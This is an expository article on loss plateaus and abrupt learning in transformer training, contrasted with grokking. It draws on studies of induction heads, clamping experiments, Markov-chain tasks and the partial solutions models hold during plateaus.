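# Loss plateaus and sudden drops in transformer training, compared with grokking

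## Two kinds of sudden improvement during training

The transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It takes a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words, digits or other symbols) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps that should each make the correct token a little more probable. Improvement is usually fast at first and then gradually slows. In some runs, however, the model stops improving for hundreds or thousands of steps and then gets much better within a short stretch of training.

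Research on transformers describes two kinds of sudden improvement. In abrupt learning, the model does poorly on both training and unseen examples until its performance on both improves together. In grokking, the model fits its training examples early but does well on unseen examples only much later. The two can look the same when researchers track only performance on unseen examples, and papers have not always distinguished them.

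### Loss, accuracy and data

The loss is the quantity that training reduces. For transformers it is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, averaged over examples. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 100 possible answers has a loss of ln 100, or about 4.6. If the model assigns the correct answer a probability of 0.6, the loss is 0.51, and if it assigns 0.99, the loss is 0.01.

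Accuracy is coarser than loss because it counts only how often the model's most probable answer is correct. An answer counts the same whether the model gives it a probability of 60% or 99%. The loss can therefore change while accuracy stays the same. For example, a model may raise the probability of the right answer from 1% to 20% and still rank a wrong answer first. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* that cross-entropy never reaches zero, and that a model with perfect accuracy can lower its loss further just by scaling up its outputs. For that reason, they reject the common summary of grokking as generalization after "zero loss". Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) use the same fact in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* to explain why the weights keep changing after training accuracy reaches 100%.

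Training loss is the loss on the examples the model trains on, and test loss, which many papers call validation loss, is the loss on examples held back from training. The possible gap between them depends on the supply of data. In fixed-dataset training, the model passes over the same limited set of examples many times, and each pass is an epoch. The gap can grow wide because the model can memorize those examples without learning anything that applies to others.

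In online training, every batch is freshly sampled, so the loss on a new batch, measured before the weights change, measures performance on unseen examples. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, draw 256 new sequences at each step, and training and test loss "essentially coincide".

### What an attention layer does

A transformer holds one vector for each position in the sequence, and attention layers move information between positions. From the vector at position $i$, three weight matrices compute a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$ gives a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

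$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j .$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $W_O$ is a fourth weight matrix. The sums stop at position $i$ because a model that predicts the next token must not use later ones. The attention map is the table of all the weights $A_{ij}$, which show how much each position draws on itself and on each earlier position. Each set of queries, keys and values makes up an attention head, and a layer usually runs several heads in parallel. A small feed-forward network, the MLP, then processes each position separately.

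For many artificial tasks, the ideal attention map is easy to write down. In Gopalani and Hu's main task, the model reads a row of numbers and must output the first number, followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. Each sum depends on only two input positions, so a good map puts almost all its weight on those two. Gopalani and Hu use a simplified attention layer without the softmax, and they see this pattern clearly only after the sudden drop in loss, with no visible sign of it before.

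### Where the training loss stood

A sudden jump in test performance is abrupt learning if the training loss was still on a plateau just before the jump, and grokking if the training loss had fallen long before.

Two invented runs on a task with 100 possible answers make the difference concrete. All the numbers in them are made up.

In the abrupt-learning run, the training loss falls from 4.6 to 3.0 over the first 500 steps, because the model learns to rule out 80 of the 100 answers. It spreads its probability evenly over the other 20, so it is right 5% of the time. The loss and accuracy then barely change until step 10,000. Over the next 1,000 steps, the loss drops to 0.05 and accuracy rises to 99%. Test loss and test accuracy match the training figures throughout.

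In the grokking run, the training loss falls from 4.6 to 0.01 over the first 500 steps, and training accuracy reaches 100%, but the model's accuracy on unseen test examples is 5%. The test loss climbs to 9, well above the 4.6 expected from random guessing, because the model gives high probability to wrong answers. The test loss begins to fall at step 10,000 and reaches 0.05 by step 11,000, with a test accuracy of 99%.

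| | Abrupt learning | Grokking |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss before the jump | Stuck at a high value | Already low |
| Gap between training and test | Little or none | Large until the jump closes it |
| What the model learns late | The hard part of the task itself | A solution that also works on unseen examples |
| Usual data regime | Online training, though fixed datasets occur too | A limited fixed dataset and many epochs |

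Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported the first and best-known real case of grokking in *Grokking*. They trained a small transformer on half of all the equations for division modulo 97 and tested it on the other half. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps, but test accuracy took nearly a million steps to reach that level and barely improved before step 100,000. Test loss rose between about step 100 and step 100,000, then fell.

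*Eureka-Moments in Transformers* (Hoffmann, Schrodi and colleagues, 2023) is an early study that contrasted its finding with grokking. The researchers trained a vision transformer on images made of two handwritten digits and two pictures of clothing. If the digits matched, the model had to classify the clothing at the top right, and otherwise the clothing at the bottom left. The loss depended only on the final answer, so the model had to discover the role of the digits on its own. It soon learned to classify clothing but in effect picked one of the two pictures at random, which gave an accuracy of 40–55%. Training and validation loss both stagnated for hundreds of epochs and then improved at the same time. With some random starting weights, this improvement did not occur within 1,000 epochs.

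The model in that experiment could see the same examples more than once, yet it still plateaued on the training data. Repeated data make grokking possible, but a plateau on repeated data can also end in abrupt learning. Whether the data are repeated is therefore a good clue to which of the two has occurred, but a poor way to define them.

### What counts as grokking

Some of the confusion about the word "grokking" goes back to the paper that introduced it. In the abstract, Power and colleagues describe networks as "grokking" a pattern in the data and add that the improvement "can happen well past the point of overfitting". This wording suggests that the delay is optional. Later in the paper, they use the word specifically for a sudden rise in validation accuracy long after severe overfitting.

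In an appendix, Nanda and colleagues say they use the term "grokking" only when training loss first improves while test loss gets worse, and test loss suddenly improves later. They do not count runs in which both losses improve together without first diverging. They say this usage differs from that of Power and colleagues but agrees with that of Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) in *Towards Understanding Grokking*.

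Liu and colleagues sort training runs into four phases, and Tian and colleagues restate the scheme in terms of accuracy. In comprehension, training and validation accuracy rise at about the same time. In grokking, validation accuracy rises much later. In memorization, only training accuracy rises, and in confusion, neither does. The scheme has no separate phase for abrupt learning because it records the order in which the two accuracies rise, not how long both stay low beforehand. A completed run with abrupt learning would count as comprehension, as would a run that improves smoothly from the start, and a run stopped during the plateau would count as confusion.

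Other definitions of grokking differ in what else they require. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) requires only that training error becomes low at one epoch and validation error becomes similarly low at a later one. The improvement "can be quite sudden" but need not be. Tian and colleagues also require that the model seem to overfit its training set for a long time before it generalizes. The invented abrupt-learning run does not meet this requirement, because its training and test figures match throughout.

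Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, conclude that the definition of grokking "is not strict". They write that researchers find a curve more grokking-like if the delay is long, if the jump is steep, and if training performance was nearly perfect beforehand rather than stagnating at some arbitrary level. Training performance matters most for the comparison with abrupt learning, because an abrupt-learning run can also have a long delay and a steep jump.

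In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) distinguish "grokking in loss", where test loss falls later than training loss, from "grokking in accuracy", where test accuracy rises sharply long after training accuracy did. They plot a single run on modular arithmetic both ways, and the two descriptions agree. Training accuracy became perfect after about 2,000 epochs, when training loss was near 0.06. Test loss fell below that level after 3,000 to 4,000 epochs, when test accuracy rose.

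On regression tasks, where the model outputs a number, accuracy can show grokking even when loss does not. These tasks have no natural definition of a correct answer, so the researcher has to choose one, such as any output within a distance θ of the true value. Kumar and colleagues took a run from earlier work in which training and test loss fell together throughout. The accuracy curves showed striking grokking for some values of θ but not for others. A small gap between training and test error is enough to produce this effect. If both errors are shrinking slowly and θ lies between them, the typical training example already counts as correct, but the typical test example does not until its error falls below θ.

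Kumar and colleagues conclude that grokking in loss is the stronger condition because it implies grokking in accuracy, but not vice versa. Their argument is convincing for regression. It has less force for classification, where accuracy has a natural meaning, although the loss still carries more information than accuracy does.

Some authors use "grokking" much more broadly. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) calls sudden transitions in the training loss "reminiscent" of grokking, though training and test loss diverged only when the model trained on a limited set of 8,192 tasks. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) apply the term to a language model that saw most of its data only about once. They adapt the definition to cover benchmark scores that surge long after the loss on a related group of training texts has levelled off. This is looser than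 a delay between training and test loss on one task, because it compares next-token loss with performance on other tasks, such as mathematics questions, after extra fine-tuning.

*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a case that is harder to classify. The network is linear and the task is noisy, so it cannot memorize the training sample. With sparse data, training error plateaued while test error stayed substantially higher, and then both fell abruptly. The paper treats the late closing of this gap as the signature of grokking and infers that grokking does not require memorization. Judged by training loss, the run is closer to abrupt learning, because training error fell along with test error. The run has features of both, and the paper suggests that the label "grokking" may cover several phenomena with different mechanisms.

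Recent papers on abrupt learning explicitly distinguish it from grokking. Gopalani and Hu say that grokking occurs with a fixed dataset, and that the idea of memorizing training data doesn't apply to their own online setting. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, describe abrupt learning as a sudden drop in training loss and grokking as a sudden gain in generalization after training loss has converged.

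The two rules usually classify runs the same way, but one is based on the data regime and the other, from Baherwani and colleagues, on whether the model fitted its training data before the jump. Their results differ on the image task of Hoffmann and colleagues, where the model trained for many epochs without fitting its training data until the jump. The data-regime rule does not clearly classify this run, whereas the rule of Baherwani and colleagues classes it as abrupt learning. Their rule is better because it distinguishes a model that has failed to fit its data from one that has fitted them without generalizing.

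### Why a test-accuracy curve is not enough

The two invented runs have identical test-accuracy curves. Both rise to 5% by step 500, stay there until step 10,000 and reach 99% by step 11,000. They differ in training loss, which at step 9,000 is 3.0 in one run and about 0.01 in the other.

The test loss helps somewhat in telling the two kinds apart. A long rise before the drop, as in the division experiment, is a sign of grokking, because the model is assigning higher probability to wrong answers. Test accuracy doesn't show this rise. In the modular arithmetic run that Kumar and colleagues plotted, test accuracy was already zero, so it stayed flat while the test loss changed.

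Abrupt learning and grokking need different explanations. An explanation of abrupt learning must show why training fails for so long to reduce the loss it optimizes. In grokking, that loss falls early, so the explanation must instead show why the weights later move to a different solution that fits the same data. A training-loss curve from the same run shows which explanation is needed, but not the mechanism. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) treats high training accuracy, the learning of a useful feature and high test accuracy as three distinct events, and warns that the delays between them can have different causes even when the learning curves look similar.

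## Induction heads and other in-context abilities that appear abruptly

In-context learning is a model's ability to improve its predictions by using earlier parts of the same input, while its weights stay fixed. For example, a model may complete an unfamiliar surname correctly because the name appeared a page earlier. Much of the research on abrupt learning concerns induction heads, which give a model a simple form of this ability. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. It relies on a head in an earlier layer, and the two form the induction circuit.

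### How the circuit continues A B C A B

Suppose a model has read A B C A B and must predict the next token. C is the natural prediction because it followed the earlier B. To predict C, the model has to move information about that token from position 3 to position 5, where it makes the prediction.

The first step belongs to a previous-token head in an early layer. At every position, this head attends to the position just before and copies that token's identity into the current position's vector. Each vector then holds two tokens:

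| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A | B |
| Predecessor, copied in by the first head | none | A | B | C | A |

The induction head is in a later layer. Its query at position 5 encodes the current token, B, and its keys encode the predecessors in the bottom row. Only position 3 has B as its predecessor, so the dot product $q_5 \cdot k_3$ is large and the softmax puts almost all the attention there. The value at position 3 encodes the token itself, C, and the head's output raises the probability of C.

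The same weights work for any tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training, because the circuit compares tokens rather than storing a list of pairs. An ordinary one-layer model cannot do this because it computes the key at position 3 from a vector that contains only C and its position, not the B before it.

### Why neither head helps on its own

In an appendix to their paper on grokking, Nanda and colleagues discuss how such a circuit can form. They trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer on random tokens in which one stretch occurs twice, such as 8 3 1 9 in the sequence 7 2 8 3 1 9 3 8 3 1 9 9 2 5. The model had to predict the repeated tokens. With fresh sequences at every step, training and test loss dropped sharply together when induction heads formed. With only 512 training examples, the same task produced grokking.

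In these sequences, a previous-token head is useless by itself. It can record that A came before B, but the tokens are random, so this gives no information about what comes after B. An induction head is also useless without that record, because its keys contain only the tokens themselves. A query for B can then match only another B, and copying that B does not help to predict C, the token that followed it.

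This is a problem for gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights. The gradient measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight with the others held fixed. If neither head exists yet, a small change toward forming one leaves the loss unchanged, so gradient descent seemingly has no signal for forming either.

Nanda and colleagues consider several explanations for how the circuit forms. In one, the weights follow a random walk until the two heads happen to work together a little, and gradient descent then completes the circuit. They doubt that this is enough, because the circuit occupies a tiny region of all possible weight settings. Internal measurements in their modular addition experiments also showed steady progress well before test performance jumped.

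Another possibility is that the previous-token head forms first because it is useful for something else, as a light-sensitive patch was useful before the eye had a lens. This is plausible for ordinary text, where the last two tokens together predict the next one better than the last token alone. It cannot explain the case of random sequences, where the head has no other use.

They find a third idea the most convincing, which they relate to the "lottery ticket" hypothesis. A network with random starting weights contains many rough fragments of possible circuits. Most are useless, and the gradients on them average out to zero, but fragments that help slightly receive a small, consistent push. For example, a first-layer head that attends equally to all earlier positions passes on a blurred mixture that includes the previous token. An induction head could make a little use of that mixture, and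 more if the first-layer head happened to attend slightly more to the previous position.

This account also explains why the loss drops suddenly. While both heads are poorly formed, improving either one barely lowers the loss, so the gradients are small. As each head improves, improving the other lowers the loss more, so the gradients on both grow until the loss falls quickly. Nanda and colleagues present all this as speculation and suspect that each of the three explanations is partly right.

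### The transition in language models

In the founding study of the phenomenon, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 transformers of different sizes as they trained on ordinary text. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. To identify induction heads, they showed each model a repeated sequence of random tokens and checked which heads attended from each repeated token to the token after its earlier occurrence.

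In models with more than one layer, in-context learning developed in a narrow window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. For the large models, this was perhaps 1–2% of the way through training. Before the window, the loss at the 500th token was less than 0.15 below the loss at the 50th. Afterwards the difference was about 0.4, nearly the same for small and large models, and it stayed there for the rest of training. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as near the start.

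Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss showed a small bump where it fell more steeply than just before. One-layer models had no bump, formed no induction heads and never learned much from context. The window did not coincide with any scheduled change to the learning rate or weight decay, and small models trained on a different dataset went through the same transition. But its timing varies between training set-ups. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports that in models of about a billion parameters, the circuit reached full size after about 6 billion tokens on one dataset and 20–23 billion on another.

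Olsson and colleagues also compared the models' predictions on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after the window, and found two changes that an induction head would produce. The models became much better at completing "Dursleys", a name that occurs several times. They became worse at predicting the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

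The shared timing is only correlational evidence. Some other change, such as the model learning to combine layers in general, could have produced both the heads and the improvement. For the large models, the researchers had as few as 15 snapshots of training, so two events could easily appear to coincide. They therefore ran two kinds of intervention.

The first experiment removed individual heads from trained models and measured the effect. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. The experiment did not include the full-scale models.

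The second intervention changed the architecture so that the circuit would be easier to build. In a "smeared key" model, each head mixes the key at one position with the key at the position before:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is a trainable number for each head, and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. In the example above, the key at position 3 can now contain B without relying on an earlier layer. If in-context learning appears only once induction heads form, one-layer models should now acquire it and deeper models should acquire it sooner, and both happened.

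The two interventions answer different questions, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Removing a head shows that the finished model needs it. The smeared key is evidence about training, because it changes when the circuit can form and the ability moves with it. Olsson and colleagues rate their evidence as follows:

| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
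|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads provide some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads provide most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

These runs fit the definition of abrupt learning only loosely. Total training and held-out loss were both still falling before the bump, but the benefit from earlier text stayed small and then rose suddenly. The transition is not grokking either, because training loss improved during it. A language model learns many things at once, and steady progress on the others can hide a plateau in one of them, a problem that small artificial tasks avoid.

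### Supplying parts of the circuit during training

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) used a task that a model can solve only from context. Each sequence shows two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a query image from one of the two classes. The model must output that class's label. Labels change at random from sequence to sequence, so memorizing a label for each character does not help.

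The main experiment used 50 characters and 5 labels. The researchers held back 4 of the 20 ordered label pairs for testing, leaving 16 for training. With 50 × 49 ordered pairs of characters and two possible queries, this gives 78,400 different training sequences. The model had two attention layers and no MLPs.

The loss first fell to a plateau at ln 2, or about 0.69, where accuracy was 50%, compared with 20% for guessing at random among all five labels. During the plateau the model had only a partial solution, meaning it had solved the easier part of the task. It had learned that the answer is one of the two labels in the sequence, but gave them equal probability. Then the loss dropped almost to zero as induction heads formed, and accuracy reached 99.99%. The model also did well on 100 unseen characters and on the label pairs it had never trained on.

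As in Hoffmann and colleagues' image task, this is abrupt learning on a finite training set. The training loss itself plateaued at ln 2, and the model became able to handle unseen sequences when that loss fell.

To find out what delayed the circuit's formation, Singh and colleagues developed a method they call clamping. From the first training step onwards, they fixed part of the circuit's internal activity at the values a finished circuit would produce, and let the model learn the rest. They used a model with a single active head in the second layer.

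| Supplied from the start | Left for the model to learn | Course of the training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same shape |
| The whole first layer | Matching and copying in the second layer | A sharper drop, over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying of the label | The first layer and matching | A short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
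| The first layer and matching | Copying of the label | A smooth decline |
| The first layer and copying | Matching in the second layer | A nearly smooth decline |

The second row is the most surprising because the plateau remained even with a perfect previous-token attention pattern, so the time needed to learn that pattern was not the only cause. The researchers conclude that three parts have to develop together: the first layer's retrieval of the previous token, the second layer's matching, and the copying of the label to the output. Earlier accounts had concentrated on the first two and treated copying as easy.

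A small mathematical model shows how parts that learn smoothly can produce a plateau in combination. Singh and colleagues use three vectors whose product must match a target. With single numbers and a target of 1, the loss becomes

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2, \qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = bc\,(1 - abc).$$

The second expression is the push on $a$. If all three numbers start at 0.01, it is about 0.0001. Once they reach 0.5, it is about 0.22, more than 2,000 times as strong. If $b$ and $c$ are already 1, the push on $a$ is $1-a$, which is strongest at the beginning, so the loss falls smoothly with no plateau. The point where all three are zero is a saddle point, where the gradient vanishes although the loss can still fall in some directions. The shapes of these curves match the clamping results well, but that does not prove that a transformer's weights follow this equation.

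The clamping experiments also showed why harder data lengthen the plateau. With more characters, the matching part took longer to learn, and with more labels, the copying part took much longer. Each change had little or no effect on how long the other part took.

The drop also came earlier with all eight second-layer heads active than with only one, although any one of them could learn the task alone. The head that learned fastest alone became the strongest in the full model. All these runs used the same random initialization, so some heads seem to have started with better weights, as the lottery-ticket explanation would suggest.

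Interaction between parts may not be the only source of suddenness, because a single layer also seems able to change abruptly on its own. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied the first-layer part in isolation by training a single attention layer on a copying task. They found that the right attention pattern appears abruptly once the amount of training data passes a threshold. The change is a discontinuous jump with the usual softmax, but without softmax the pattern develops smoothly after a definite onset. Their theory concerns the amount of data, whereas the clamping experiments concern training time, so the two results do not conflict.

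### Simple statistics first

The plateau at ln 2 raises the question of whether a partial solution helps or hinders a model in learning the full one. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues tested this in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) using Markov chains, random sequences in which the probability of each token depends only on the token before it. Every training sequence came from a newly drawn table of probabilities, so the model had to estimate the table from the sequence itself. Most experiments used sequences of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of two or three.

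A good estimate requires counting. If the current token is $i$, the best prediction for token $j$ is

$$\frac{c_{ij} + 1}{N_i + k},$$

where $c_{ij}$ is how often $j$ has followed $i$ so far, $N_i$ is how often any token has followed $i$, and $k$ is the number of different tokens. Suppose that there are three tokens and that B has occurred four times with a successor, which was C on three occasions. The predicted probability of C after B is then 4/7. To compute this, a model needs an induction head that attends to every token that followed an earlier B, and not just to one of them.

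Two-layer transformers learned the task in stages. At first they gave every token the same probability. They then quickly learned to predict each token according to its overall frequency in the sequence, ignoring the current token. The loss improved only slightly for a long time before a second rapid drop brought it close to the best possible value. At the end of training, the attention maps showed the induction circuit. The same pattern appeared with ten random seeds, though the timing of the second drop varied. One-layer models never progressed beyond predicting from overall frequencies, even with eight times as much training.

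This was online training, and training and held-out loss were stuck together and fell together, so it counts as abrupt learning.

Edelman and colleagues then changed the data so that overall frequencies carried no information. Models trained on these data learned much faster and had no long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of sequence. The partial solution had apparently been slowing the models down. This result is better evidence of that than the order of the stages, since a simple solution could come first without causing delay. But the change also altered the training data in other ways, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the partial solution.

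A simplified version of the model suggests how the delay arises. It has a list of weights $v$ for the first layer and a matrix $W$ for the second, and its score for token $i$ at position $p$ is

$$f_{p,i} = \sum_{t \le p} \mathbf{1}\{x_t = i\} \sum_{s \le t} v_{t-s+1}\, W_{x_p,\,x_s}.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{x_t = i\}$ equals 1 where token $i$ occurs and 0 elsewhere. The weight $v_1$ controls how much the first layer uses the current token, and $v_2$ controls how much it uses the previous one. If only $v_2$ is nonzero and $W$ matches each token with itself, the score counts how often $i$ has followed the current token. If only $v_1$ is nonzero and all entries of $W$ are equal, the score counts all occurrences of $i$ so far.

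Edelman and colleagues calculated the first steps of gradient descent for two tokens, starting from uniform weights. In the first step, the entries of $W$ that match a token with itself grow about four times as much as the others, which is the right direction. The first layer's largest update, however, is to $v_1$, which favours overall frequencies. $v_2$ becomes the largest only in the second step, when $W$ is partly in place. The first layer thus gets a useful signal only after the second layer has begun to match tokens.

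This calculation covers very little of a real training run. The simplified model also spent much less time, if any, on overall frequencies than the transformer did, and the researchers call the evidence that real transformers learn the second layer first "not so clear". But the staged pattern does extend to harder tasks. When each token depended on the two before it, the model passed through four stages, with a long plateau between drops.

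### Three numbers and the length of the context

The tasks so far required the model to use the context. Reddy (2023), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, studied a classification task that a model can solve either by reading the label from examples in the input or by storing the link between class and label in its weights. Reddy represented each class by a random vector of 63 numbers and used a small network with two attention layers, plus a classifier powerful enough to memorize every class.

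Earlier research had found that certain properties of language data affect which route a model takes. These include a large number of classes, very unequal class frequencies, and "burstiness", the tendency of related items to appear close together. Reddy reproduced these effects in the small network and described the induction head with three parameters that set the attention scores directly. Reddy also tracked the head's formation with progress measures, which change gradually while the loss or accuracy is still flat and predict the sudden change. Singh and colleagues note that such measurements are correlational, unlike clamping.

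According to the summary in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025), the training loss fell sharply when in-context accuracy rose. This is the pattern of abrupt learning. If the model had already memorized the classes, its training loss would have been low before then.

Muşat and colleagues later derived a similar three-parameter description from gradient descent. Their model, a simplified two-layer transformer, takes $N$ pairs of items and labels, followed by a query item, and must output that item's label. The items and labels are random vectors of length $D$. The model has $28D^2$ weights, or 280,000 if $D$ is 100.

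They proved that just 19 numbers describe all these weights throughout training, whatever the size of the model. The proof assumes that every weight starts at zero, that each step uses the average gradient over all possible data, and that rotating the data vectors does not change how probable they are. In experiments with standard training, the final weights had the predicted structure, and only three of the 19 numbers had become large:

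- $\alpha$ makes each label attend to the item just before it, like a previous-token head.
- $\beta$ makes the query attend to the label whose preceding item matches it.
- $\gamma$ passes the label found in this way to the output.

The loss dropped as these three numbers grew. When the researchers fixed the other 16 at zero, the induction head formed in almost the same way and slightly sooner, so those 16 had not been contributing to its formation.

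For the three numbers alone, Muşat and colleagues proved that $\gamma$ always emerges first, then $\beta$, then $\alpha$. At the start, attention is uniform and the model can only output an average of the whole context. This average includes the correct label, which makes it slightly better than no output, so $\gamma$ grows. The advantage shrinks as the context gets longer, and the time $\gamma$ needs to emerge is proportional to $N$.

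The circuit's first useful signal comes from uniform attention, which gives each position an average of itself and all earlier positions. The first item therefore makes up half of the average at the first label, a quarter at the second, and a sixth at the third. Each item makes up a larger share of the average at its own label than at any later one, so the second layer has something to match before the first layer has learned anything. This is very close to the suggestion by Nanda and colleagues that an induction head could use a uniform first-layer head. But all the weights start at zero here, so the model has no parts that happen to be useful at initialization, and uniform attention is enough to start forming the circuit, at least in this task.

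However, the signal is very weak, and the time needed to learn $\beta$ grows with $N^2$. Once $\beta$ and $\gamma$ have been learned, the gradient for $\alpha$ becomes large and the circuit is soon complete. The total training time also grows with $N^2$, so for long contexts, doubling the number of pairs roughly quadruples it. Measured training times followed this prediction. The proof requires further simplifications, including mutually orthogonal vectors and a query that always refers to the last pair.

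In this theory, every step uses the whole distribution of possible data, so training and held-out loss cannot differ. The model learns its partial solution in time proportional to $N$ but completes the circuit only after time proportional to $N^2$. The interval between the two is the plateau, which grows with $N$, and the theory therefore describes a case of abrupt learning. Muşat and colleagues suggest that burstiness in natural text might shorten the plateau by bringing related items closer together, as if the context were shorter, but they leave that idea for future work.

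## What a model outputs and represents during the plateau

Induction heads are one kind of circuit that can form while the loss is stuck. Gopalani and Hu examined the outputs and internal vectors of small transformers for features that plateaus share across tasks. They found that during a plateau the model has a partial solution, it outputs the same few tokens repeatedly, and its vectors for different positions point in almost the same direction.

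### The moving-window-sum task

Their main task, with its sums of neighbouring numbers, is called the moving-window sum. The input is 16 random whole numbers from 1 to 16 and a separator token, and the 16 correct outputs are

$$y_1 = x_1, \qquad y_i = (x_{i-1} + x_i) \bmod 17 \quad \text{for } i \ge 2.$$

"Mod 17" means the remainder after division by 17. If the inputs begin 5, 14, 9, 3, the outputs begin 5, 2, 6, 12.

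The model has one single-head attention layer followed by an MLP. Its attention is linear, meaning it has no softmax. Gopalani and Hu chose this design because Hoffmann and colleagues had argued that the softmax contributes to plateaus by weakening gradients. If a model without softmax still plateaus, the plateau must have another cause.

The model trains online in batches of 256 with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. The learning rate is constant and there is no weight decay, so the sudden drop cannot come from a scheduled change in the training procedure.

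The loss barely falls between about step 50 and step 150, then drops sharply. Gopalani and Hu saw the same behaviour with more layers, more heads, vectors of other lengths and plain gradient descent. The plateau was longer with softmax attention.

### Partial solutions and the height of the plateau

During the plateau, the model gets the first output right, which is a plain copy of the first input, but does poorly on the other 15. This is enough to calculate roughly where the loss on the outputs should level off. The sum of two random inputs is almost equally likely to leave any of the 17 remainders. A model that knows nothing about the sum can do no better than give each remainder a probability of about 1/17, at a cost of ln 17, or 2.83 nats (the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms). If the first output costs almost nothing, the averages over all 16 outputs are

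$$\text{loss} \approx \frac{0 + 15 \times 2.83}{16} \approx 2.66, \qquad \text{accuracy} \approx \frac{1 + 15/17}{16} \approx 12\%.$$

The full training loss also covers the input numbers. These are random, so the loss on each is at least ln 16, or 2.77 nats, however good the model becomes.

Almost all of the improvement in loss comes from combining both inputs. A model that has found $x_i$ but not $x_{i-1}$ can rule out only one of the 17 remainders, because $x_{i-1}$ is never 0, so its loss on that output falls only from 2.83 to 2.77.

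An earlier study found a similar match between the height of a plateau and a simple strategy. Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024), in *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, trained BERT, a transformer that sees a whole input at once and fills in hidden entries. The inputs were 7 × 7 matrices of rank 2, in which every entry is a sum of two products:

$$X_{ij} = U_{i1}V_{j1} + U_{i2}V_{j2},$$

where the $U$ and $V$ values are random numbers between −1 and 1. The entries are therefore related, and the visible ones carry information about the hidden ones. The researchers hid each entry with a probability of 30% and used 256 new matrices at every step. The mean squared error over all entries plateaued and then dropped suddenly near step 15,000.

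Before the drop, the model had learned nothing about the relations between entries. It copied the visible entries and output about 0 for the hidden ones, where its mean squared error was 0.2236. Always answering 0 would give almost the same error, because the expected error would then equal the variance of an entry. Each entry is the sum of two products with a variance of 1/9 each, so its variance is 2/9, or about 0.222.

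Two tests confirmed that the model was only copying its input. When the researchers replaced the symbol for a hidden entry with the token for 0.44, the model output about 0.44 there. It also copied matrices of unrelated random numbers. Attention played almost no part at this stage. Forcing every head to attend equally to all positions left the error on hidden entries at 0.2236. At the end of training, the same intervention raised that error from 0.0128 to 0.2183, close to its plateau level.

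BERT could already copy entries during the plateau, which was easy because it produces each output at the position of the corresponding input. Gopalani and colleagues also trained a small GPT model, which reads the incomplete matrix first and then writes out the full one. To copy an entry, this model has to fetch it from an earlier position, and its loss dropped suddenly when it learned to do so. In both models, the part learned late required moving information between positions.

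A harder task can have several plateaus, each with its own partial solution. The models that Edelman and colleagues trained on Markov chains predicted the next token from overall token frequencies before they learned to use the current token. Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, studied sequences in which each token depends on the three before it. The plateaus in test loss matched the losses of simpler predictors, which count the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of a shorter context.

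They also explain why training can linger at such a solution. If $p_\theta$ is the model's prediction and $p$ the true probability of the next token $s$ after the sequence $x$, the gradient with respect to a weight $\theta_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_s \big(p_\theta(s \mid x) - p(s \mid x)\big)\, \frac{\partial \log p_\theta(s \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right].$$

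The bracket multiplies the model's error by the sensitivity of its prediction to the weight. A model that uses only the last token, and predicts as well as possible from it, still makes errors on individual sequences, but they average to zero over all sequences with the same last token. If the sensitivity also depends only on that token, the errors cancel and the gradient is zero, even though a better solution exists.

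Varre and colleagues prove that, in a simplified two-layer transformer, the gradient at these partial solutions approaches zero as the sequences and the weights grow without limit. In a real model, the gradient is small but not zero. The proof makes long plateaus plausible but does not predict how long they last.

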